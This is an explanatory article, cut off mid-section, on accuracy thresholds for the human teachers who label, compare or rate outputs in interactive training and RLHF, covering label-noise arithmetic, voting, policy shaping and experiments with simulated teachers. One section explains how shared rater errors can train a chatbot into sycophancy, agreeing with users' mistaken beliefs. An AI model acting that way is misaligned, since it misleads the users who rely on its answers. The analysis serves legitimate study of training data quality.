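# Accuracy thresholds for human teachers in interactive model training

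## Human teachers, the training loop and the accuracy gate

An accuracy threshold for human teachers is the lowest share of correct answers that an AI developer will accept from the people whose judgments train a model. Many AI systems learn partly from human judgments. Workers mark what an image shows, contractors choose the better of two chatbot answers, and trainers approve or disapprove of a robot's movements. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model to fit these judgments. The word "teacher" covers all of these people, who are called labellers, annotators, raters or trainers in publications.

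Teachers make mistakes, mostly for ordinary reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists lack of interest, fading attention, shortage of time, and payment per example, which gives people a reason to cut corners. A developer who sets an accuracy threshold therefore needs to know why training requires a minimum, how to choose it and test people against it, and what happens to the model when a teacher's accuracy later falls.

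The practice has several roots. By 2008, researchers who bought labels from online crowds were already trying to control human error. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues) cites work from that year on correcting labellers' biases and modelling noisy labellers. Interactive machine learning is a little older. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to human-computer interaction research in 2003, for systems whose users look at the output, correct it and see the model change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make chatbots usable, came later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it from experiments with simulated agents, through a 2017 study on robots and Atari games,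 to language models from 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022.

AI models now do part of this teaching. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert reports that model-written answers have largely displaced human-written ones as examples for models to imitate. But leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they still need people to establish ground truth and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. If he is right, the work left to human teachers is harder on average than it was, which makes their accuracy more of a concern.

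### Once round the loop

In the traditional workflow, a developer collects data, trains a model, inspects the result and perhaps starts again weeks later. Interactive training removes that delay. The model's current behaviour determines what the teacher sees next, and the teacher's answers change the model.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a complete training loop in which a simulated robot was trained to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short clips of its movement and chose the one closer to a backflip. The software fitted a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) to the person's choices, and the robot practised by trial and error to raise its score. As the robot improved, the person compared new pairs of clips, which the software selected because its estimate of the better clip was least certain.

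The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Making them took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. On average, the person spent at most four seconds on each choice, and the robot practised for nearly five minutes per choice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. Human teachers are useful for such tasks because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to specify. However, with so few choices guiding so much practice, a careless choice can have a large effect on training.

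Loops differ in how often the model is updated and in who picks the questions. Some systems update after every input, while others wait for a batch. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how Anthropic typically repeated the process weekly, each time giving crowdworkers fresh models to compare and collecting new preferences. When the machine selects the examples and the teacher only labels them, researchers call this active learning. *ICE* (2014), which presents a platform for non-experts, reserves the term interactive learning for systems where the teacher can also suggest examples or features. The distinction matters little for accuracy thresholds, because in both arrangements the teacher's answers affect which questions come next.

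### Labels, comparisons and approval

A label is an answer from a fixed set. In Crayons, the image tool that Fails and Olsen built, a user brushed over a few pixels to mark them as foreground or background. The system then divided the whole image, and the user added strokes wherever it was wrong, for example along the edges of a hand.

In a preference comparison, the teacher says which of two outputs is better. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow, the teacher might pick a reassuring reply over a brisk one. Researchers often prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because people give them more consistently. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the full paper behind the backflip, reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

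In TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone published in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and approves or disapproves of its actions as they happen. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the scale as −1, 0 or +1, for negative, neutral or positive feedback. A trainer teaching a simulated frog to reach water might give +1 for a hop towards the pond. The agent learns to predict these reactions and, in the version that *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes, chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most approval over time.

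People can also teach by demonstrating a task or correcting a movement halfway through. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified the feedback they found along nine dimensions. Labels, comparisons and approvals have the advantage that a developer who has reference answers can score them by counting how many match.

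A teacher's accuracy is harder to define for some tasks than for others. When a teacher labels pixels, each one either belongs to the hand or does not. When a teacher compares two answers, Lambert points out, the preferred one is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. TAMER goes further and assumes that the trainer has a reward function in their head, so an outsider has no independent way to tell whether the trainer is mistaken.

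### How RLHF uses the answers

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. A policy maps situations to actions, and for a chatbot it is the language model. Developers normally begin with a model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers to instructions.

Teachers compare pairs of this model's answers. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, usually a further-trained copy of the same language model, which takes in a piece of text and puts out a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

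P(teacher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training shifts the scores to make the teachers' choices more probable. A mistaken choice shifts them in the wrong direction by the same rule, because the formula has no term for whether the teacher was right.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, Lambert gives figures of 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. No teacher reads the answers during this stage, and the reward model scores every answer using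 what it learned from the teachers, including their errors.

In offline RLHF, a developer goes through the steps once with a fixed set of comparisons. Online RLHF gathers more comparisons along the way, so it counts as interactive training. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers take on the extra expense because the reward model has learned from the initial model's outputs, which are mostly mediocre, and its scores drift away from human preferences as the outputs improve. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by mixing new comparisons with the old ones, training new reward models on the mixture, and using those to train new policies. Their crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on the static data alone.

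### Accuracy, and where a gate can sit

Accuracy is the share of a teacher's answers that match a stated standard, and the noise rate is the share that do not. A teacher who matches the standard on 90 of 100 items has an accuracy of 90% and a noise rate of 10%.

Both figures need to be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give, which is 50% with two equally likely answers. A teacher who knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and flips a coin on the rest will have an average accuracy of k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 70% therefore corresponds to k = 40%, which means the teacher guesses on the other 60% of the questions. With three equally likely answers, the chance level falls to 33%, so 70% would be a better result.

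A developer needs gold items, which are questions with answers settled in advance, to measure a teacher's accuracy. A gate is a rule that uses this measurement to admit a teacher's feedback to training only while the teacher meets a stated condition. The threshold, or pass mark, is the score at which the gate opens or closes.

A developer can test teachers before they start by giving candidates sample questions and accepting only those who score above the threshold. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labellers partly by their agreement with its own researchers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A developer can also keep testing during the work by mixing gold items, which have known answers, with the ordinary questions and suspending anyone whose running score drops too low.

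The last place for a gate is between storage and training, where the developer inspects the collected answers and decides which to use. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor, worth around $500,000, under which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. He expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, while instructions and methods are still being worked out. Because the developer is judging answers at this stage, it can discard a good teacher's work from a bad week without dismissing the teacher.

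How fast the loop runs determines which of these gates can help. Crayons updates its model right after each brushstroke, so there is no store of answers to inspect, and a check during the work will catch a poor teacher only after some of the harm is done. Weekly batches leave time for inspection, but delay can make the data less useful. Comparisons help most when the answers being compared come from the current model or a close relative, and Lambert warns that data which cannot go smoothly into the training pipeline often goes stale. If a developer rejects a batch, the model may have changed by the time the replacement arrives.

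### Why a wrong answer matters more inside the loop

A wrong label in a fixed dataset weakens what the model can learn, and the developer may have to buy extra labels to compensate, but the other items do not change. Cui and colleagues describe how, in interactive training, the agent's queries affect the teacher's response, which affects the training data, which then informs the agent's later behaviour. One wrong answer can therefore change the model and, through it, the questions that follow.

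Amershi and colleagues recount that Thomaz and Breazeal found people much readier to reward an agent than to punish it, and that Knox and Stone later confirmed this. Knox and Stone found that this bias led many agents in training to avoid the goal their trainers wanted them to reach, although a uniform bias towards praise would not change the ranking of actions in a static table of ratings. This probably happens because reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then earn no more reward. A frog trained to reach water, for example, does better by staying on land if it maximises its long-run total reward. The trainer then sees a lot of aimless hopping and few arrivals at the water, and has less chance to teach the frog to go there.

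The choice of questions can make teachers' errors more harmful. Software that selects the pairs it is least certain about, as OpenAI's did, gets the most information from each correct answer, but it also has the least other evidence to offset a wrong one. People may also find these pairs the hardest to judge, although a pair that an untrained reward model is uncertain about can be obvious to anyone watching.

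However, the loop also lets a competent teacher repair damage. Crayons users, for example, could see a misclassified region at once and paint over it. The loop can also improve the teacher. Amershi and colleagues describe students who, while training gesture-controlled musical instruments, learned to recognise noise in their own examples and supply clearer ones. Going back to a fixed dataset is not a safe alternative either. When the 2017 study gathered all its comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely.

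The loop therefore magnifies the effects of both good and bad teaching. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) warns that uninformed feedback risks wasting the annotation effort and ultimately compromising the model. Repair depends on the teacher noticing the problem. A teacher can easily correct a careless mistake in the next round, but one who has misunderstood the task will approve the damaged output again. An entry test offers only partial protection, because its questions were written before training and the model may soon produce output unlike anything on the test.

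## How wrong answers weaken the training signal

A model needs about 25 times as many answers to learn the same thing from a teacher who is right 55% of the time as from one who is right 75% of the time. Wrong answers cancel correct ones, and the remaining signal is harder to distinguish from chance. This arithmetic assumes that the teacher's mistakes are random. Extra answers cannot correct for mistakes that consistently lean the same way.

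### Accuracy near the chance level

Suppose a teacher chooses between answers A and B, and A is correct. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. A teacher with accuracy p chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so their average score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a teacher with accuracy p averages 2p − 1. A perfect teacher therefore averages 1, a teacher at 75% averages 0.5, and a guesser averages 0. This average equals k in the earlier calculation, the fraction of questions a teacher knows the answer to if they flip a coin on the rest. In a hundred answers from a teacher at 75%, the 25 wrong ones cancel 25 of the right ones, leaving a net signal of 50 right answers.

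Wrong answers cancel right ones, so a teacher who is right with probability p gives a signal 2p − 1 times as strong as a perfect teacher's. For the weaker signal to stand out equally well from random scatter, the scatter must shrink by the same factor. The average of n answers scatters around its true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the number of answers needed grows as 1/(2p − 1)². A teacher who is right 75% of the time gives half the signal and must therefore give four times as many answers as a perfect one, twice what cancelling alone would require.

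For example, suppose that polite replies are better than blunt ones in 55% of comparisons, and a reward model has to pick up this slight advantage from teachers' choices. A textbook chapter, *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, derives what the model will see. If the noise rate is η, which equals 1 − p, then

observed frequency = η + (1 − 2η) × true frequency.

When teachers are right 75% of the time, polite replies win 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 52.5% of the recorded comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for the polite replies' lead over 50% to equal two standard errors, a common rough test of whether a pattern is real.

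| Teacher's accuracy | Signal (2p − 1) | Labels, relative to a perfect teacher | Polite replies win | Comparisons for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 55% | 400 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 54% | 625 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 | 51% | 10,000 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 | 50.5% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 50% | no number is enough |

The same gain in accuracy saves a much larger share of labels when the teacher is near chance. Raising a teacher from 55% to 60% cuts the number of labels needed by three quarters, while raising one from 90% to 95% cuts it by about a fifth. The rule is most exact for faint patterns like this one. When correct labels would make the pattern obvious, a perfect teacher needs only a handful of examples, and a teacher near chance needs even more labels relative to a perfect one than the rule predicts.

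### Learning from noisy examples

The theory goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which describes a customs official who wants a rule for recognising smugglers on sight. During training the official searches every traveller, but each search gives the wrong verdict with probability η, independently of the others. Even the correct rule will disagree with some of these verdicts, so the official picks the rule with the fewest disagreements.

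The correct rule disagrees with the verdicts at a rate of η. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers disagrees at a rate of

η + d(1 − 2η).

If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers disagrees with 23% of the verdicts, while the correct rule disagrees with 5%, so the official can soon tell the two apart. If 40% of the verdicts are wrong, the rules disagree with 44% and 40% of them, and the official needs many more travellers to be sure which rule is better. The factor 1 − 2η is 2p − 1 in different notation. By contrast, a longer list of candidate rules requires few extra examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

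The official does not need to know the error rate beforehand. The correct rule disagrees at exactly the rate η, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure first guesses that the rate is below 1/4, then tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on, collecting more examples each time. The total number of examples again grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², apart from a logarithmic factor. A developer could therefore in principle estimate teachers' accuracy from the training data, without any gold items. This is much harder in practice, because the correct rule has to be among the candidates, the errors have to be independent, and Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even for very simple kinds of rule.

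### Below 50%

When a teacher is right exactly 50% of the time, the labels contain no information about the correct rule. Below 50%, the labels are informative again, but they point to the opposite rule. A teacher who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse the answers. Otherwise the model learns the opposite of what the developer wants, and more labels make it learn this more reliably.

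A teacher who guesses on two-choice questions gets about 50% right, so a score far below that usually means the teacher has misunderstood something, such as which button marks the better clip. Clearing up the misunderstanding is probably safer than reversing the labels, since the teacher may have misread one instruction and followed the rest. On a short test, a score just below 50% may also come from unlucky guessing.

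The accuracy threshold is lower when there are more than two possible answers. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain neural networks can approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, just under 90% of the labels can be wrong. However, the proof assumes that the wrong labels are spread evenly across all the other classes and that the amount of data grows without limit.

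### Taking a vote

A developer can also ask several teachers the same question and keep the majority answer. If three teachers each have accuracy p and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time (34.3% for all three being right plus 44.1% for exactly two). At 45% accuracy each, the vote is right about 43% of the time, which is worse than any one of them. Larger panels widen the difference: with five teachers, the vote is right 84% of the time at 70% accuracy and 41% at 45%. Gains are small when teachers are only slightly better than chance. A panel of eleven teachers at 55% is right 63% of the time, which is still worse than one teacher at 70%.

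Voting can also be a poor use of good teachers. By the squared rule, matching one answer from a perfect teacher takes about nine answers from teachers who are 70% accurate if they vote in threes, but only about six if each answers a different question. When questions are plentiful, as when a model generates them, the developer often learns more by asking new ones. Voting makes more sense when each individual label has to be right, as when the developer is preparing gold items. A developer who knows each teacher's accuracy can also give the better teachers' votes more weight.

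All of these figures assume that teachers make mistakes independently. For a question with a given correct answer, one teacher's mistake does not change the chance that another makes it too. If three teachers who are each 70% accurate all fail on the same 30% of questions, their majority is still right only 70% of the time, and the developer has paid for two redundant answers.

### A learner that allows for its teacher's mistakes

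Instead of hoping that errors will cancel, a developer can build the teacher's error rate into the learning algorithm. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, did this for agents that learn from approval and disapproval. TAMER treats these reactions as something like a reward. Policy shaping treats them as evidence about whether an action was the right one, and the strength of the evidence depends on C, the probability that a reaction is correct. If an action has received d more approvals than disapprovals, then

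P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

The calculation starts from even odds, and each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C). Only the difference between approvals and disapprovals matters, so three approvals and no disapprovals have the same effect as ten approvals and seven disapprovals. A stricter version, for situations with a single best action, also uses reactions to the alternatives.

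With C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds by 4, so three net approvals give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98%. With C = 0.6, each approval multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and three net approvals give 77%. The less accurate teacher needs about ten net approvals to reach 98%. Because 40% of their reactions are wrong, that takes about 50 reactions on average, compared with about five for the 80% teacher to reach three net approvals. This tenfold difference is close to the ninefold difference that the squared rule predicts.

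An incorrect value of C makes the learner miscalculate how likely an action is to be right. If it uses 0.8 when the true value is 0.6, then after three net approvals it assigns a 98% probability to an action that has a 77% chance of being right. That estimate implies an error in about one of 65 such cases, but the actual rate is more than one in five.

Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of misjudging a teacher's accuracy in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Their simulated teacher reacted to half the actions and was right 80% of the time. The learner gained almost nothing from the teacher when it assumed an accuracy of 55%, but it learned faster when it assumed 100% than when it assumed the correct figure. The researchers warn that overestimating accuracy can still lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare, and they recommend erring only slightly on the high side.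 Trusting the teacher too much probably did little harm in these games because the learner also learned from the game's score, which could correct the resulting mistakes. In the last stage of RLHF, the language model learns only from the reward model's score, so I expect overconfidence to do more harm there.

An ordinary reward model has no setting like C, although its data may be very noisy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are wrong. Under the squared rule, a 20% error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about 3, and a 40% rate multiplies it by 25. Noise also narrows the gap between scores. If one answer is definitely better and 20% of the choices are wrong, the reward model learns an 80% preference for it, a lead of 1.4 points on the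 Bradley-Terry scale. With 40% wrong choices, the lead is 0.4 points. The better answer still scores higher, but a small estimation error can now reverse the order.

Ordinary training makes this worse because it gives the most weight to choices that strongly contradict the model's current scores, and these are often mistakes. Wang and colleagues change the training formula to allow for an assumed noise rate, so that such choices have almost no influence. They also prove that assuming too much noise does not change the best solution. This is compatible with the Pac-Man and Frogger results, because the proof concerns where training ends up, while the games measured how quickly the agent learned. However, the correction reduces the maximum influence of any one choice to a third of its usual level at an assumed noise rate of 20%, and to a tenth at 40%. A correct choice that contradicts a badly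 mistaken reward model also loses its influence. The method assumes that every pair has a definite right answer and that errors are equally likely on all pairs, conditions that human teachers rarely meet.

### Errors that lean the same way

Random errors fall in no particular direction, so they cancel out as answers accumulate, while systematic errors add up. Systematic errors can arise when a teacher prefers longer replies regardless of content, believes a common myth, or leans towards one answer when tired.

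Angluin and Laird give an example in which uneven error rates lead the learner to the wrong rule even though most labels are correct. Suppose 10% of items are of a rare kind and 90% of a common kind, and teachers mislabel 60% of the rare items and 48% of the common ones. The correct rule disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong. A rule that gets every common item right and every rare item wrong disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so it fits the data better, and collecting more data makes its advantage clearer.

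The same thing can happen with teachers who look competent. The members of a team might each be right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where they share a misconception. Their average accuracy is 70%. If they were equally accurate on every question and erred independently, a large enough panel would get almost everything right. With the misconception, no panel gets much above 80%, because voting makes the answers to the last fifth worse. One teacher gets 30% of those questions right, a vote of three gets 22%, and a very large panel gets almost none. A pass mark based on overall accuracy cannot distinguish this team from one whose errors are random.

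A single teacher can repeat an error as well. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 people, assuming C = 0.7, and noted that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In the extreme case, a teacher always gives the same verdict on the same action, so three approvals provide no more evidence than one. With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is right is then 80%, compared with 98% if the three approvals were independent.

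Cederborg and colleagues also tested a simulated teacher whose feedback was perfectly consistent but based on only one way of winning at Pac-Man. It always rated good moves from other winning strategies as bad. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with people who had received open-ended instructions. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that agents did better with people because people could approve of more than one good strategy, even though their judgments were less uniform.

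The worst case is an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy under random noise at any rate below 50%, but under adversarial noise the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels as if all were correct. If an adversary picks the 10%, the model's error may never fall much below 10%, however many labels the developer buys. Most teachers are not saboteurs, but a shared misconception can concentrate their errors on one kind of question, much as an adversary would.

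### Classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, showed how well random errors cancel in practice. For each correctly labelled image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 images with random labels. With 100 added, about 11% of the labels were correct, compared with 10% by chance, and their best network still recognised more than 90% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

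To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The signal, measured as the share of labels certain to be correct, was 4.6 times weaker. The square of 4.6 is about 21, so the increase in data roughly matches the theoretical rule.

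Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the errors cancel because training averages the corrections from a batch of examples before changing the network. Random labels push the network in conflicting directions, while correct labels push it the same way. Larger batches made their networks more tolerant of noise. An interactive system that updates after every answer has no batch to average over, so it may tolerate less noise than the networks in these experiments.

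The researchers also tried biased errors, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. In some runs, the most common wrong label was the digit that networks most easily confused with the correct one. The networks performed about as well as they did with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct label.

Writers on AI alignment disagree about what this implies for human teachers, whose mistakes are often systematic. Optimists point out that the networks learned despite very systematic mistakes, such as many 1s being labelled as 7s. Critics reply that the correct label was still the most common one. A classifier outputs the label with the highest predicted probability. It can therefore learn that 20% of 1s are labelled 7 and still output 1 every time, but it would output 7 if most 1s were labelled 7.

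The critics' explanation does not account for all the results. Accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, fell as the researchers added random labels, even though the correct label remained by far the most common, perhaps because the network had too little data to average out the noise. But the critics are right that the experiment was limited. Rolnick and colleagues always kept the correct label more common than any wrong one, and the errors they added depended only on an image's class, not on the image itself. Human errors depend on the item, and on some items most people are wrong. The networks were also small by current standards. Larger ones in the study tolerated noise better, but a larger network still cannot detect from the labels alone that the majority is mistaken.

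### Sycophancy as a shared mistake

Preference data can teach a chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief and the teacher must choose between a reply that politely agrees and one that corrects the user. Some teachers hold the same belief, and others find agreement more pleasant or the correction too blunt. Wang and colleagues list social bias and lack of professional knowledge among the causes of wrong preferences, and either could lead many teachers to the same wrong choice.

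If teachers choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time, their accuracy on these pairs is 40%. Taking the majority vote of three teachers raises the share of agreeable choices to 65%. A reward model trained on the individual choices scores the agreeable reply about 0.4 points higher, and reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen this slight preference. In the standard mathematical treatment, which Wang and colleagues restate, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of one reply over another by e^(score difference/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the chatbot chooses the agreeable one 98% of the time after training.

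The same amplification helps the developer when most teachers are right. If 60% of teachers preferred the correct reply, the chatbot would give it 98% of the time. With enough data, whether teachers are right more than 50% of the time on each kind of question therefore matters more than how far above 50% they are.

An overall score can easily hide a teacher's leaning toward agreeable answers that are wrong. Suppose the agreeable answer is wrong in 5% of pairs, and teachers are right on 40% of those pairs and 80% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is 78%, so a pass mark of 75% would admit them. Raising the pass mark to 79% would exclude them, but it would also reject teachers who have no such leaning and are a little less accurate throughout. To detect the leaning, the developer needs gold items in which the agreeable answer is wrong, and has to score them separately.

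## What experiments show when teachers are made less accurate

When researchers deliberately lowered a teacher's accuracy, a simulated cleaning robot gained almost nothing from advice that was wrong 20% of the time, while a language model still improved when 45% of the comparisons it learned from were wrong. In nearly all such experiments the teacher is a program, because researchers can set a program's error rate exactly, which they cannot do with a person. The results are therefore a better guide to the effects of random errors than to those of human errors.

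### Advice to a cleaning robot

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge and move a cup out of the way. At each step the robot chose one of seven actions, such as picking something up or moving its hand to the left. It earned 1 point for finishing, lost 1 point for a mistake that ended the attempt, such as trying to pick up a second object while holding the first, and lost 0.01 points for any other step. The teacher was another program that had already learned the task, and it told the robot which action to take on about a quarter of the robot's steps.

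The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice, which they call consistency, and trained 100 robots at each setting. At 75%, the robots did not do significantly better than robots with no teacher, and at 80% they still behaved much like robots with no teacher. At 95%, they did about as well as robots with perfect advice. Most of the teacher's benefit therefore appeared between 80% and 95% accuracy. A teacher choosing at random among seven actions would be right about 14% of the time, so a teacher can be far more accurate than chance and still provide no significant benefit.

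Wrong advice did a lot of damage in this task because it often ended the attempt, losing the robot a full point and sending it back to the start. If an attempt includes four pieces of advice and any wrong one ruins it, a teacher who is right 80% of the time gets all four right in 41% of attempts, compared with 81% for a teacher who is right 95% of the time. The real effect was milder because some wrong advice in the experiment only wasted a few steps, but errors still accumulated over an attempt.

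When the teacher was 75% accurate, the robots' reward tended to fall slightly as the teacher commented on more of their steps. Cruz and colleagues also tried robots that followed only some of the advice. When the advice was perfect, a robot that followed a quarter of it still did much better than a robot with no teacher. When the advice was poor, the robots that followed the least of it did better than those that followed more, because they chose more of their own actions.

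The program that performed the task best was not the best teacher. It had specialised in the shortest route to a clean table and averaged 0.11 points per attempt during its own training. Another candidate had explored both possible routes and averaged slightly below zero, but robots learned faster from it and ended with higher rewards. The specialist had never visited some situations that beginners get into, so it could not give useful advice there. A developer who tests human teachers faces the same problem if all the test questions come from competent performances.

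The 95% figure is not a reliable guide to other tasks, because the robot's world had only 53 possible states and both teacher and learner were programs. The experiment does show that the accuracy a teacher needs depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how well the learner would do alone.

### Approval with a known error rate

Learners tolerate more errors when the teacher only reacts to their actions. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) simulated a teacher that marked every action as right or wrong while one learner sorted objects and another found its way through a maze. The study ran 1,000 training sessions for each error rate and recorded how many actions were needed for 99% of the sessions to succeed. The last column of the table gives the increase that the squared rule from the previous section predicts.

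| Wrong feedback | Sorting: actions needed | Maze: actions needed | Increase, sorting | Increase, maze | Increase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | learning failed | learning failed | – | – | no number is enough |

Both learners needed more extra feedback than the rule predicts, especially in the maze. This is partly because the table describes the slowest sessions, which are most affected by a run of bad luck. The loop probably also contributes, because wrong feedback sends the learner into parts of the maze where it has to take more actions.

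Najar and colleagues conclude that learning succeeds as long as the teacher gives correct feedback most of the time. However, they tested no error rate between 30% and 50%, the range where the number of reactions needed should rise fastest. At a 45% error rate, the squared rule predicts a hundredfold increase, so the sorting task would need about 50,000 reactions. At five seconds each, these would take a person some 70 hours, which makes such an inaccurate teacher impractical even if learning would eventually succeed.

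A worthless teacher can also make a learner fail at a task it could learn alone. In the maze, learners with only a scoring formula always succeeded, although some needed around 25,000 actions. When the researchers added feedback that was wrong half the time, the learners failed. The feedback came after every action and drowned out the formula's signal, which was clear only at the goal. In the Pac-Man and Frogger experiments, the game's score could make up for a teacher's mistakes, but that teacher was far more accurate and commented less often.

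The same study shows how much a learner's design affects its tolerance of wrong feedback. In some sessions the teacher also made a gesture that indicated the correct action, and the learner had to work out what each gesture meant. With correct gestures and 30% wrong feedback, the maze learner needed 135 actions. Without gestures it needed 393, even when all the feedback was right. Gestures helped because the learner could combine its experience from every place where it had seen the same gesture, so errors in one place had less influence.

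Wrong gestures could cancel this benefit. With correct feedback and 30% wrong gestures, the maze learner needed 253 actions, still fewer than it needed without gestures. With 50% wrong gestures, it needed 1,756, four times as many as without gestures, even though the correct gesture was still more common than any single wrong one.

### People compared with a perfectly consistent program

The Pac-Man study with 26 volunteers is one of the few to compare human teachers directly with a simulated one. People's advantage over the single-strategy program, described in the previous section, was larger on a second board that Cederborg and colleagues tested. Agents there averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with the program (18 more) and 413 with people who had received open-ended instructions (59 more).

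The volunteers and the program all rated the same moves, taken from videos of games the experimenters had played. An agent then used these fixed ratings while it played 1,000 games. People therefore did not do better just because they saw more informative moves. But no volunteer watched the agent learn, so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed and corrected its later mistakes, or misled it in new ways.

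The wording of the instructions made almost as much difference as having a human teacher. People stayed silent about 30% of the time. To find out what their silence meant, the researchers told half of the volunteers after the open-ended round that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. With this group's ratings, the average score on the second board fell from 413 points to 371, about the same as with the program. The other half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and their ratings gave an average of 410. Both groups gave these ratings at the end of the session, so tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

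A few sentences of instruction thus removed 42 of the 59 points that people had added. If a teacher's answers become less useful after such a change, a developer who looks only at the teacher's score may blame the person for a fault in the instructions. The answer key can also mislead a developer. If Cederborg and colleagues had marked the volunteers against the program's strategy, they would have counted some approvals of good moves as errors, and the better teachers might have failed.

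### Wrong labels and missing labels

An accuracy threshold that excludes some teachers usually leaves the developer with fewer labels, at least for a while. *The Effects of Reluctant and Fallible Users in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson, 2020) tested whether wrong labels or missing ones do more damage. The learners started with almost no labelled data and received items one at a time in a stream. One stream came from sensors worn by ten people doing twelve physical exercises, and the other consisted of 50,000 artificial data points in five classes. A simulated user gave a wrong label, or failed to give one, at rates of up to 50%.

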